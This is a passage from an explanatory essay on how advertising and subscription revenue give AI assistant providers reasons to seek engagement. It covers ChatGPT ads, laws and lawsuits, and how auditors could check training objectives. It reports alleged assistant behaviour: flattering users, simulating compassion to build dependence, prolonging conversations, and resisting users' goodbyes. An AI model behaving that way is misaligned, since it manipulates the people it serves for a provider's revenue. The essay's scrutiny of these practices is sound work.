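Companies that sell subscriptions still care about return visits because users have to renew, even though extra messages cost money and bring in none. If the habit of writing 60 messages makes Ana just over one percentage point more likely to pay another $8, the provider gains more than the nine cents it spends on computing.

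Usage fees give providers the most direct incentive to increase usage. They mostly apply when another business builds a product on the model. That business sees the bill and can switch to a cheaper supplier. But its users may not see the bill, and if the business runs a companion app, it may want long conversations too.

A provider paid for each advert shown earns more when the assistant gives more replies. Payment per click instead rewards conversations that lead to a purchase, so the provider could even benefit from getting Ana to decide quickly, as long as she decides to move.

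### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October, which suggests that many had tried the platform and left.

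ChatGPT shows adverts on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that adverts don't influence answers and that advertisers can't see conversations or memories. During the test, OpenAI keeps adverts away from users it believes are under 18 and from topics such as health and politics. Its examples of excluded topics don't include decisions about jobs. Free users can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

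Descriptions of how OpenAI chooses adverts differ. Its February text lists the conversation's topic, past chats and past interactions with adverts. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in August that adverts depended on the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. In October, Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* described guidelines that also include the user's apparent intent and, when personalisation is on, some signals from wider use of ChatGPT. The personalisation setting may explain the difference. In any case, a system that infers what Ana is trying to do can serve advertisers as well as it serves her.

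Advertisers can pay for each view or each click, and Qazinform reports that OpenAI recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Both ways of charging give OpenAI a reason to show more adverts or make them harder to ignore. AdExchanger reports that within months the adverts went from a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label to no box and a small label off to the side. OpenAI says its adverts remain distinct from answers.

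Adverts may become harder to tell apart from conversation. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses in September. A removal firm's agent could answer Ana's questions about the move at length, but the firm would have no reason to make it ask whether she should stay.

Keeping adverts out of an assistant's answers doesn't fully stop advertising from influencing what the assistant is optimised for. Suppose a company compares two versions of its assistant, neither given any information about adverts, and keeps the one that earns more. Over many releases, this favours whatever style leads people to see or click on adverts. OpenAI's promise that it optimises answers for helpfulness would rule this out if the promise also covers the choice between versions. A January 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives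 judged OpenAI's pledge on time spent harder to keep than its other promises about advertising.

### Laws on engagement-seeking design

Most of the rules in force regulate warnings and particular harms instead of what a company trains its assistant to maximise.

| Rule | Date | Main duties that bear on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled; publish and follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm; remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break |
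| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | The draft of December 2025 barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since 2 February 2025 | Do not use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm |
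| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |

The California law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant could fall under the definition when used by someone like Karim, the widower who wants company in the evenings. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

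An earlier version of the bill came closer to regulating what chatbots are optimised for. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. The clause would have been hard to enforce, since useful answers also encourage people to come back. Without it, though, a company can train for engagement and still comply by sending reminders.

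China's draft addressed the company's purpose directly. It also said that services offering emotional companionship must not obstruct users who want to leave, which would cover the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. A company can easily evade a ban on a design goal if regulators can see only the finished product, because it can describe the same training as an effort to improve satisfaction.

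The European ban avoids part of this problem by covering techniques that distort behaviour even if the company did not intend it, so regulators don't always need to prove an objective. They do have to show that the technique is manipulative, deceptive or exploitative and that significant harm is at least likely. An assistant that merely kept Ana talking past her deadline would therefore probably fall outside the ban. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot.

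On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. The commission asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. It used a power that lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders created no new duties for the companies, but they covered the kind of internal information that tests of a chatbot can't reveal.

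### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reports Idaho's claim that this trust and dependence increased engagement, subscriptions and advertising revenue.

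The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They argue that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, which they can try to prove by comparing the company's public claims with what it knew. They want courts to order changes to the product, penalties and damages. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also seek the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and that nobody has proved the allegations in court.

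OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that it wants industry-wide policies. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the reply and reports that in August 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards. These protections may reduce harm to young people, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI designed the product to increase use.

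The lawsuits could reveal more about the objective than any published statement has. If they reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the states can ask for the test results on HH and employees' messages about them. A settlement before then could leave those records private.

### What outsiders can check

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What only internal records can show |
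|---|---|---|
| "The assistant doesn't flatter users" | Its replies to test conversations, with and without a user profile | Whether the company saw the problem before release |
| "Adverts don't influence answers" | Whether matched accounts with and without adverts get different recommendations | Whether advertising revenue affects which version the company keeps |
| "We don't optimise for time spent" | How often the assistant prolongs conversations | The reward signals, their weights and the measures used to compare versions |
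| "Behaviour problems can block a release" | Whether released versions have known faults | Which versions the company blocked, and why |

Outside tests can show that a product is harmful, whatever its developer intended, and for many users that is enough. These tests can't establish what the product was optimised for, because very different training can produce the same behaviour. Outsiders also test a version that is already public, so by the time they find a fault, people have been using it.

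Access to the training objective wouldn't be enough either. The company chose HH over other candidates for public release, partly based on an A/B test. A company could train on helpfulness alone, release whichever of 20 versions brings the most people back, and truthfully say that it never trained on engagement.

An auditor would therefore need a record of each release decision. It should list the reward signals and their weights, the measures the company chose in advance, the results for each candidate version, any staff objections, and the name of the person who approved the release. With several records, the auditor could look for cases where the version that did better on one measure did worse on another. Suppose a company made 30 comparisons in a year, and in eight of them the version with more return visits helped fewer users reach their goals. The auditor could learn little about the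 company's priorities from the other 22. If the company released the version with more return visits in seven of those eight cases, its choices would be better evidence of its objective than its principles are.

Companies have fair reasons not to publish all of this. Competitors could copy their methods, and small groups in a test may be identifiable. A confidential auditor could address both problems by publishing only whether the company kept its commitments. But employees may write less down once they know an outsider will read it, and that is harder to prevent. The testers' doubts about HH are on record partly because people discussed them in a Slack channel, and a company worried about audits might prefer to hold such discussions in person. Requiring companies to record objections and protect the staff who raise them would reduce that risk but not remove it.
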